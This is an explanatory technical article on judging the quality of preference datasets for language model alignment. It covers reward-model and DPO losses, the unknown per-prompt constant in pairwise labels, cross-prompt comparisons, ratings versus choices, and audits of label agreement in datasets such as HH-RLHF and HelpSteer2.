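# Measuring the quality of preference datasets for language model alignment

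## What a preference dataset contains and how it is used

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts for a language model, each with two responses and a label that marks one of them as better. Developers use these datasets for alignment, the part of training in which they try to make a model behave as people want. Before alignment, a model has mostly learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text. That text contains many bad answers, so a model that predicts it well does not necessarily answer well. Developers could pay experts to write good answers for the model to imitate, but Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that comparisons are often easier to collect.

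Methods for judging the quality of a preference dataset are much less settled than methods for training on one. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found no rigorous method for comparing public preference datasets, only summary statistics such as the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

In a made-up example, the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg if I want a hard yolk?" Response A is "Ten to twelve minutes. Put it in cold water afterwards so that it stops cooking." Response B is "Four minutes is enough." An annotator reads both and picks A, so A is the chosen response and B is the rejected response. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up one preference pair. The label records which response the annotator preferred, but not why, and usually not by how much.

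### Training a reward model

The older way of using preference pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward, meant to reflect how good the response is. They then adjust the language model so that its responses get high rewards.

Annotators supply choices, though, and a reward model has to produce numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that every response has a reward, and that the log-odds of one response beating another equal the difference of their rewards:

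$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1-P(A \succ B)} = r(x,A)-r(x,B)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,A)$ is the reward of response A to that prompt, and $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B. Solving for the probability gives

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the good egg answer has a reward of 2.0 and the bad one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so annotators should pick A roughly 82 times in 100. Rewards of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82, because only the difference enters the formula.

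Chess ratings work the same way, and a reward difference of 1.5 corresponds to a gap of about 260 Elo points. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) checked whether human choices follow this curve by comparing the predicted probabilities with their annotators' choices. The match was very close for reward models trained only on helpfulness judgments, while models trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments were slightly under-confident.

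To fit a reward model, developers look for the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice they minimise this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), and $D$ is the dataset. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the pairs in $D$, and $r_\phi$ is the reward model, where $\phi$ is the set of all its adjustable numbers. The difference between the two rewards is the reward margin.

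In the egg example, the margin is 1.5 and the loss is $-\log 0.82$, or about 0.20. If the annotator had clicked on the wrong answer, the margin would be −1.5 and the loss 1.70. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the margin is one minus the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, so it would rise from 0.18 to 0.82. A wrong label on an easy pair like this one therefore produces a gradient about four and a half times as large as the right label would, at least once the reward model has begun to tell good answers from bad ones.

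The loss also treats slight and strong preferences the same, and most datasets discard the information needed to tell them apart. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to rate the strength of each preference from 1 to 3 and multiplied each pair's loss by that rating. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response, the weighted loss scored 92.7, a small gain over the plain loss's 91.5.

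In the second stage the language model itself changes. It is now called the policy, because one can see it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Developers train it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a copy of the language model from before preference training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without this penalty the policy could drift towards strange text on which the reward model's scores mean little, or settle on a single high-scoring answer.

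At this stage the policy writes its own responses. Given the egg prompt, it might produce "Boil it for eleven minutes", and the reward model would score that new response. Responses A and B can now influence the policy only through the reward model.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization or DPO, starts from the same objective, reward minus a penalty for drifting. For any given reward, the best policy under that objective has a known form:

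$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

In words, take the probability that the reference model gives to each response, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute. But one can turn the equation round and express the reward through the policy:

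$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the term cancels. What is left gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],\qquad s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

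This is the reward-model loss with each reward replaced by $s_\theta(x,y)$, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The difference between the two responses' values is the implicit reward margin.

When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the implicit margin of the egg pair is zero and its loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose that after some steps the policy gives response A twice its old probability and response B half. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implicit margin is then 0.14, which gives a 53% chance that A wins. To reach the 82% of the earlier example, the probability of A relative to B would have to grow by a factor of more than three million. Factors this large are possible because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities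 of its tokens, so small changes multiply over a few hundred tokens.

DPO trains the policy directly on the responses in the dataset, typically making the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, so the source of those responses matters. In the original recipe, developers sample both responses from the model they are about to train, which makes them on-policy data. Many people instead download a public dataset of responses written by other models. For that case, Rafailov and colleagues advise first training the model on the chosen responses, which narrows the mismatch between the model and the data.

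Preference pairs are still widely used. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) calls the pairwise format dominant in alignment, but also describes a move towards scoring whole groups of responses for tasks such as mathematics. The open language model *Olmo 3* (2025) was trained with DPO, partly on pairs that needed no judge. Its developers took the chosen response from a large model and the rejected one from a model about fifty times smaller, relying on the large model being better.

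### Five datasets that recur

Research on data quality often uses the same few public datasets. One is Anthropic's HH-RLHF, where "HH" stands for "helpful and harmless". Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and picked one of two responses at every turn. In the helpfulness part, they picked the more helpful response. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response, so the response they picked is the one to avoid. Bai and colleagues recorded how strong each preference was, dropped the weakest and weighted the rest equally.

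In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of crowdworkers to rate responses. They drew four responses to each prompt from a pool of 17 models, and GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Comparing the scores of the four responses to a prompt can yield up to six preference pairs.

The prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, mostly concern harm. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected separate labels for which of two responses was more helpful and which was more harmless. Clear instructions for breaking into a car could therefore be labeled the more helpful response but the less harmless one.

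HelpSteer2, from the chip company NVIDIA, is small and expensive by comparison. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had at least three people rate each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes, and discarded about half of all the annotations. After rating the two responses to a prompt, the annotators also chose between them directly. These choices showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the cases where both responses had the same helpfulness rating, so ratings and direct choices do not always carry the same information.

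The fifth dataset belongs to Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how GPT-4o rated several responses to each prompt on four aspects. The highest-rated response became the chosen response, and a lower-rated one became the rejected response. Some of the responses are on-policy, which is one reason the institute's *Tulu 3 datasets* page offers separate mixes for the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models (parameters are a model's adjustable numbers).

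| Dataset | Size | Source of responses | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | about 162,000 pairs | Anthropic's own models, mostly with 52 billion parameters | crowdworkers |
| UltraFeedback | 63,967 prompts, 340,025 pairs | 17 models of very different ability | GPT-4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 44,600 prompts, 166,800 pairs | Llama models fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction data | people and AI jointly |
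| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts, two responses each | NVIDIA models (86%), Mixtral (8%), people (6%) | at least three people per response |
| Tülu 3 preference mix | 271,409 pairs (8B), 334,302 pairs (70B) | a pool of models and Tülu 3's own outputs | GPT-4o |

### Label, pair and dataset

Any of these datasets can have faults in the labels, in the pairs of responses, or in the collection as a whole. Each kind of fault needs a different fix, and a score that detects one kind may miss the others.

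The label of the egg pair is wrong if it names "Four minutes is enough" as the better answer, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses corrects it. Whether a label is wrong depends on the standard used to compare the responses, though, and annotators often disagree even when they share a standard. A label that is right for one purpose can also be harmful for another. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness labels did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and that those trained mainly on harmlessness labels did much worse than chance at judging helpfulness.

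A pair can be poor even with a correct label. If the two responses were "Five minutes" and "Four minutes", the first would be rightly preferred because it is slightly closer to the truth, but it would still leave the cook with a soft yolk, and DPO would push the model towards saying it. Wang and colleagues gave annotators the option "Neither response is valid" for such cases and left those judgments out. If both responses said ten minutes in slightly different words, the label would be close to random. Song argues that a model also learns little from the opposite extreme, a perfect answer paired with nonsense. Relabelling cannot fix these pairs, because they need better responses.

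Other faults only show up across many pairs. The chosen answer about the egg is longer than the rejected one, which is fine in a single pair, but if the chosen response is longer in nine pairs out of ten, a model may learn to write at length. *Olmo 3* reports this bias in its own data, since large models tend to write more than small ones, and describes keeping only those chat pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. Coverage also has to be judged across the whole dataset, since even ten thousand faultless pairs about boiling eggs would not improve a model's programming.

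### The outcomes that a score should predict

Scores for labels, pairs or datasets are useful to the extent that they predict the results of training. Some researchers check them against reward-model accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. Others use the win rate, the share of prompts on which a person or a judge model (a language model used as a grader) prefers the trained model's response to that of a fixed opponent. A win rate depends on the judge and the opponent as well as on the trained model. Other measures include the average reward a reward model gives the trained model's responses, and task benchmarks such as mathematics problems with known answers. Cui and colleagues reported accuracy and win rates for UltraFeedback, while *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five DPO datasets on 14 task benchmarks,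 so a dataset that does well in one study may not have been tested on the measures used in the other.

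## What a choice between two responses to one prompt cannot show

A label in a preference dataset compares two responses to the same prompt. It doesn't show how good either response is on its own, or how either compares with a response to another prompt. This limits every score based on such labels, including those from reward models trained on them.

### A free constant for every prompt

Take any reward $r$ and add a number $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the response:

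$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)$$

For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the added number cancels:

$$r'(x,A)-r'(x,B)=r(x,A)+c(x)-r(x,B)-c(x)=r(x,A)-r(x,B)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only this difference, so $r$ and $r'$ predict the same choices and have the same loss, however many labels the dataset holds. This is true even if the added number is different for every prompt.

Suppose a dataset has two prompts. One is the question about boiling an egg, this time with an excellent answer and a good one. The other is about how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. "Let it dry and wash it next week" is a bad answer, and "Iron the stain; heat dissolves wine" is a terrible one because heat sets the stain.

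| Response | Label | True reward | Rewards from a model with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg, excellent answer | chosen | 4 | 0.5 |
| Egg, good answer | rejected | 3 | −0.5 |
| Wine, bad answer | chosen | 1 | 3.5 |
| Wine, terrible answer | rejected | 0 | 2.5 |

In both columns, the chosen response in each pair scores 1 point higher than the rejected one. Both columns therefore give a 73% probability that annotators pick the chosen response, and a loss of 0.31 per pair. But the model in the last column scores the advice to iron the stain above the excellent answer about the egg. A developer who used that model to select the best two of these four responses would keep both answers about wine.

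The constant $c(x)$ does no harm in policy training, because the policy only has to choose among responses to the same prompt. The best policy under the usual objective is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Adding $c(x)$ to the reward multiplies this by $\exp(c(x)/\beta)$ for every response to the prompt, and the factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. The constant also cancels in reward margins, which are differences between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt.

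Rewards learned from choices between two responses to one prompt can mislead a developer who uses them to compare responses to different prompts, for example by dropping every response below some reward or comparing the average rewards of two datasets with different prompts. Wang and colleagues found that their best Bradley-Terry reward model gave the responses in RewardBench rewards between −33.5 and 2.7, which are meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. They therefore recommend such models for picking the best of several responses to a prompt, but not for applying one cutoff to a whole dataset.

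### Small differences, large differences and double failures

A single label also doesn't show how much better the chosen response is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators pick the better response 55% of the time if its reward is higher by 0.2, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Labels from a hundred annotators would make these two cases easy to tell apart, but most datasets record one choice per pair. A reward model can recover some of this information by learning from many similar pairs.

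The reward margin between two responses measures annotators' agreement more than the importance of the difference between the responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that each annotator has a personal bias for or against each response, so the spread of these biases sets the unit of reward. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, so the margin for that pair would be large even though the mistake hardly matters.

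Asking annotators how strong a preference is recovers some of this information. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the two helpfulness ratings differed by one point for 58.0% of slight preferences and by three or four points for 93.4% of strong preferences. But even an exact record of every difference would not determine the constant. In the table above, an annotator could report "better by exactly 1" for both pairs without showing that the responses in one pair were good and those in the other were bad.

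A choice between two responses also doesn't show whether both fail. When annotators have to pick one anyway, the resulting label looks like any other. HelpSteer2-Preference lets annotators select "Neither response is valid", but most datasets have no similar option. Finding out how much the absolute quality of the responses matters for training requires experiments that vary it directly.

### Selecting responses across prompts

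The algebra allows a reward model to be as wrong across prompts as the one in the table. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested how real reward models behave, using 378 prompts from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. Each prompt had four responses, all with human ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4. They had a reward model score all 1,512 responses, kept the 30% with the highest scores regardless of prompt, and computed the average human rating of those they kept.

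A random selection would average 2.83, and sorting by the human ratings gives the ceiling of 3.73. Six open reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 3.20 to 3.33. A reward model can fall short of the ceiling because it ranks the responses to one prompt wrongly, or because it takes too many responses from the wrong prompts. To separate the two causes, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept each model's ranking within every prompt but used the human ratings to decide how many of its top-ranked responses to take from each. This raised the average by 0.36 to 0.48 points, a gain they call the allocation headroom. Correcting the rankings within prompts would have added only another 0.035 to 0.055.

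So about nine tenths of the shortfall lay between prompts. Some of that is probably noise, since only one person rated each response and the ideal allocation benefits from every generous rating. Each of the three models trained on ratings had less allocation headroom than any of the three trained on pairwise choices. This fits the algebra, though two of the models trained on ratings had HelpSteer itself in their training data.

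The constants do not seem to be entirely arbitrary, because removing them made the selections worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. To remove them, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated twelve further responses to each prompt and subtracted their average reward from the rewards of the four original responses, which left every ranking within a prompt unchanged. The models' average reward for a prompt also correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. The pairwise loss does not require a reward model to give higher rewards to prompts with better answers, but the models had evidently learned to do this to some extent, perhaps because one network has to score all prompts.

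Relying on this would be risky. In HelpSteer, 26% of the variation in human ratings lies between prompts. In HelpSteer2 almost none does, yet 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' rewards there lay between prompts. Much of that between-prompt variation must have come from something other than quality as people rated it. The same cutoff also kept different shares of the two datasets. For five of the six models, a cutoff that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2.

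The most direct evidence comes from reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained themselves. When a model learns to predict ratings, its squared error on the $n$ responses to one prompt splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j-h_j)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j-\bar e)^2+(\bar r-\bar h)^2,\qquad e_j=r_j-h_j$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward of response $j$, $h_j$ is its human rating, and a bar means the average over the responses to the prompt. The last term compares the average reward with the average rating. It is the only term that changes when a constant is added to all the rewards for the prompt, and it cannot be computed from pairwise labels.

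They trained small reward models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) in three ways: with the full loss, with the average ratings shuffled among the prompts, and without the last term. On 1,123 new prompts, the larger model trained with the full loss selected responses whose average rating was 0.118 points higher than those selected by the model without the last term, and 0.111 points higher than those selected by the model with shuffled averages. The smaller model's gains were similar in size.

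The model without the last term still ranked responses within a prompt best of the three, ordering 76.1% of pairs correctly against 75.3% for the full loss. A benchmark such as RewardBench, which only compares responses to the same prompt, would have favored the model that made the worse selection. With HelpSteer2's preference pairs as training data, the full loss also beat an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model by 0.180 points.

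All these gains concern the selected responses. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned models on data selected with and without the prompt averages and detected no difference between the models, so it is still unclear how much selecting data better in this way improves the final model.

### Pointwise training on pairwise labels

When the data are preference pairs, developers tend to do better with a pairwise loss, which uses only the difference between two responses, than with a pointwise loss, which treats each response separately, even though a target for each prompt's average helps. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared eight training methods from the same family as DPO. Four were pairwise, including DPO, and four were pointwise. The pointwise methods raise the score of every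 chosen response and lower the score of every rejected one, whatever the gap between them.

All eight methods started from the same model and trained on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, with settings tuned separately for each method. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the pairwise methods had win rates of 19.0% to 21.5% on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, while the pointwise methods had win rates of 13.5% to 17.3%. Every pairwise method also beat every pointwise one with Mistral 7B. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model the results were mixed, and on an easy summarization task nearly all the methods won more than 90% of the time.

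Gorbatovski and colleagues trace the gap to what they call prompt-specific bias. This is the average score of the responses to a prompt, the very quantity that $c(x)$ shifts. A pairwise loss pushes the chosen score up exactly as hard as it pushes the rejected score down, so it never pushes on their average. One of the pointwise methods, ASFT, has the loss

$$-\log\sigma(r_w)-\log\sigma(-r_l)$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the chosen and the rejected response. Its derivative when both scores rise together is $\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l)-1$. For the egg pair, with scores of 4 and 3, this comes to 0.93, so training pushes the two scores down on balance. The push stops only when they lie equally far above and below zero. In this way the loss gradually erases the difference between a prompt with good answers and a prompt with bad ones.

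According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, this work uses up capacity that the model could have spent on pairs it still ranks wrongly. They tested the idea on artificial data, using tiny networks and a bonus that raised both scores for half of the prompts. Without the bonus, pairwise and pointwise losses did equally well. With it, the pointwise losses did worse in networks with about three hidden units but matched the pairwise losses in networks with more than four. Similarly, in the language models, the gap appeared only when the task was neither very easy nor very hard for the model. This is still only indirect evidence about an 8-billion-parameter network, and it covers only training on a fixed dataset.

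This does not contradict *Poolwise*, where attention to the prompt's average helped. The reward models in *Poolwise* were trained on ratings, which record how good each response is. A preference pair lacks this information, so a pointwise loss has to treat every chosen response as good and every rejected one as bad. In the example of the egg and the shirt, it would treat the good answer about the egg as bad and the bad advice about the stain as good.

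### Comparing responses to different prompts

Annotators could supply the missing information by comparing responses across prompts. For example, they could judge whether the good answer about the egg answers its question better than the bad one about the shirt answers its own. With enough of these comparisons to link all the prompts, only one constant for the whole dataset would remain undetermined.

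Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to compare only responses to the same prompt, and argue that cross-prompt labels should even be more accurate. They note that annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, and write the probability of a correct label as $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the size of the true difference in reward and $\beta$ is the annotator's skill. Two responses that one model writes to the same prompt are often about equally good. Its responses to different prompts tend to differ more, because the model also handles some prompts better than others.

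Suppose the rewards for each prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average reward also varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 1. The average gap in reward between two responses is then about 1.13 if they answer the same prompt and 1.60 if they answer different prompts. By the formula of Sun and colleagues, an annotator with $\beta=1$ would correctly label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs and 72.5% of cross-prompt pairs. Sun and colleagues prove that cross-prompt labels are at least as accurate on average if each prompt's rewards have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution and the annotator's accuracy rises with the gap at a decreasing rate.

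Sun and colleagues then trained reward models on 40,000 simulated labels for prompts from HH-RLHF, using an existing reward model as the annotator. They tested each trained model by having it pick the best of 500 responses and checking the simulated annotator's score for that pick. Cross-prompt labels led to better picks in both parts of HH-RLHF. The advantage was largest when the two responses to each prompt were nearly equal in quality, and small when they were the best and worst of ten. Randomly drawn pairs, which are what developers usually have, were nearly as close in quality as the pairs the researchers had deliberately matched.

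The weak point is the assumption that annotators are as good at comparing responses to different prompts as they are at comparing responses to the same prompt. A simulated annotator only has to compare two numbers, while a person has to weigh an answer about eggs against one about shirts. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025) asked people to make such comparisons in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*. On summaries of Reddit posts, two annotators agreed 69% of the time when the summaries were of the same post and 62% of the time when the posts differed. On prompts from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, they agreed 70.1% of the time when the prompt was the same and 68.8% when the prompts differed. If wider gaps between responses had made the task easier for people, agreement should have risen.

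The cross-prompt choices still contained information that the ordinary labels lacked. Bansal and colleagues found that annotators (people and GPT-3.5 together) had a clear preference in 71% of comparisons between two responses that had both been chosen, or both been rejected, in their original pairs. One rejected response suggested that a scratching dog might have dry skin and need a bath. Another replied to a request for chili recipes with a statement that it had no experience in cooking. Annotators preferred the advice about the dog because it at least answered the question.

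A "chosen" label is weak evidence that a response is good. When annotators compared chosen responses with rejected responses to other prompts, they did not prefer the chosen response in 48% of the comparisons. They preferred the rejected response in 19% and saw no difference in 28%.

DPO cannot use these comparisons as they stand, because the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt. The method of Bansal and colleagues, joint preference optimization (JPO), replaces the probability of a response given its prompt with the probability of the prompt and the response together:

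$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_w,y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w,y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_l,y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l,y_l)}\Big)$$

If the two prompts $x_w$ and $x_l$ are the same, the prompt's probability cancels, leaving the DPO loss. If they differ, training also changes the probability the model assigns to the prompts, a side effect that DPO does not have.

Bansal and colleagues used JPO to train Mistral 7B on both same-prompt and cross-prompt labels, then measured how often the model's responses beat the reference responses in the datasets. JPO's win rate was 5.2 points higher than DPO's on summaries and 3.3 points higher on the helpfulness prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, a broader set of instructions, JPO gained 1.8 points in length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for judges' tendency to favor longer responses.

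JPO had twice as many labels as DPO in this comparison, so the gain might simply have come from more data. In a second run on the summaries, Bansal and colleagues replaced half of the same-prompt labels with cross-prompt ones and kept the total fixed. JPO still won 71.9% of the time, 4.2 points more than DPO. Cross-prompt labels alone gave 71.7%. These results suggest that the gain came more from the type of label than from the number of labels. However, GPT-3.5 both supplied the training labels and judged the summaries, which may have favored a model trained on more of its labels.

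Some comparisons across prompts make little sense. Bansal and colleagues give the example of comparing a response about cooking fried rice with one about stealing a neighbor's wifi, where annotators would probably react to the request rather than the quality of the answer. They suggest comparing responses only when their prompts are fairly similar.

### Ratings, choices and the people who give them

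Ratings record absolute quality more directly than comparisons do. HelpSteer2-Preference allows an unusually fair test of the two formats because its ratings and choices cover the same prompts and responses. The choices correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings. Annotators rated both responses just before choosing between them, which probably raised this correlation.

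Wang and colleagues trained one reward model to predict the helpfulness ratings and another on choices weighted by strength of preference. The models scored almost the same on RewardBench, at 93.0 and 92.7 respectively. Training on the ratings first and then on the choices gave 93.7, so each format contained information that the other lacked. The model trained on ratings also produces rewards on the original scale from 0 to 4, where 3 means "mostly helpful" for any prompt. RewardBench does not measure this advantage, because it never compares responses to different prompts.

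Ratings seem to give more information than choices. The main argument for choices is that people tend to make them more consistently. Two people may agree that one response is better but disagree on whether it deserves a 3 or a 4, because one of them is stricter.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts rate 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The experts agreed more on the rankings from the comparisons, with a Kendall's W of 0.795 against 0.697 for the ratings (1 is complete agreement, 0 is none). They made many more comparisons than ratings, but agreement was still higher for the comparisons when Zhao and colleagues used equal numbers of both.

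For text, the evidence is more mixed. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge the same translations in three ways: marking the errors in one translation at a time, marking the errors in two translations side by side, or choosing the better of two without marking errors. The table shows their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

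| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Marking errors, two translations side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |

Choosing between two translations was only slightly more consistent than marking errors in one translation at a time, though Song and colleagues estimate that it cost about a third less. Consistency improved more when translators saw both translations together and still marked the errors in each. They were also much more likely to mark the same error in both translations when both contained it. For Chinese to English, the share rose from 27% to 68%.

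This suggests that much of the benefit of comparison comes from seeing responses side by side, and that annotators can do this while still making absolute judgments. The annotators of HelpSteer2-Preference already worked this way.

When rating everything is too expensive, a few ratings may be enough to set the scale. Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to order the paintings, and used only the ratings on which the experts largely agreed as fixed points. With these fixed points, two methods of turning comparisons into scores gave almost the same results, differing by an average of 0.157 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The average difference rose to 0.282 points without them. For a preference dataset, the equivalent would be to rate a small share of the responses and compare the rest, including some across prompts, because comparisons within a prompt cannot place responses to different prompts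 on the same scale.

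## Audits of existing labels

The simplest way to check a dataset's labels is to have several people label the same pairs and count how often they agree. In early datasets, they agreed on 60% to 80% of pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that the labelers of OpenAI's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. For HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers. The researchers had selected crowdworkers for their writing rather than for their agreement with anyone, and had largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

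### Agreement corrected for chance

Two annotators who tossed coins would still agree on half the pairs. Cohen's kappa, which *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) and many other dataset papers report, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement, and $P_e$ is the rate one would expect if the annotators chose independently but each kept their own habits, such as picking A slightly more often than B. The scale is the same as for Krippendorff's alpha, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 pairs:

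| | Second annotator picks A | Second annotator picks B |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator picks A | 38 | 12 |
| First annotator picks B | 15 | 35 |

The two annotators agree on 73 of 100 pairs. The first picks A half the time and the second picks it 53% of the time, so $P_e=0.50\times0.53+0.50\times0.47=0.50$, and kappa is $0.23/0.50=0.46$. With the same expected agreement, raw agreement of 63% would give a kappa of 0.26.

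The correction for chance agreement matters more when one answer is rare. If two annotators each flag 10 of 100 responses as harmful and agree on 88, the raw agreement rate is 0.88, but $P_e$ is 0.82 and kappa is only 0.33.

Newer datasets do not show clearly better agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, including judgments that NVIDIA had left out of the published dataset. The weighting penalizes a disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale, so "slightly better" against "much better" lowers kappa only a little. *SHARD* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.48 for three crowdworkers choosing the more helpful of two responses, with ties allowed, but only on 50 pairs. These kappas are only roughly comparable because the scales differ.

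Clearer instructions can increase agreement on labels. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset about harmful prompts, discarded much of its early ranking data because researchers and annotators disagreed about what made a response harmless. Better criteria raised agreement by about 15%.

Even a precise agreement rate does not determine how many labels are wrong. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each annotator independently picks it with probability $q$. Two annotators then agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. Agreement of 72.6% implies that $q$ is about 0.84, so 16% of labels would be wrong. But the rate would be the same if everyone agreed on 45% of the pairs and opinion were evenly split on the other 55%, and then there might be no mistakes. Researchers have to look at the pairs themselves to tell these situations apart.

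### A committee of reward models

The most detailed audit of this kind is *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024). It used eight reward models that score highly on RewardBench to rate both responses in every HH-RLHF pair, and counted how many gave the chosen response the higher reward.

| Models that agree with the label | Helpfulness part | Harmlessness part | Whole dataset |
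|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.78% | 8.02% | 7.11% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.23% | 30.94% | 18.66% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.59% | 38.74% | 37.16% |
| All 8 | 42.40% | 22.29% | 37.07% |

About 26% of the labels contradicted most of the models in the committee. In one pair where the label contradicted every model, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen response advised talking to the dog and letting it explain what it needed, while the rejected one suggested a bed and some toys.

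Yeh and colleagues drew 40 pairs at random from each of the four groups, half from each part of the dataset, to find out what explained the votes. Three annotators labeled all 160 pairs and explained their decisions. As in the original project, they had no strict definition of "better", but they could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". The more models had agreed with the original label, the more often the new annotators agreed with it too.

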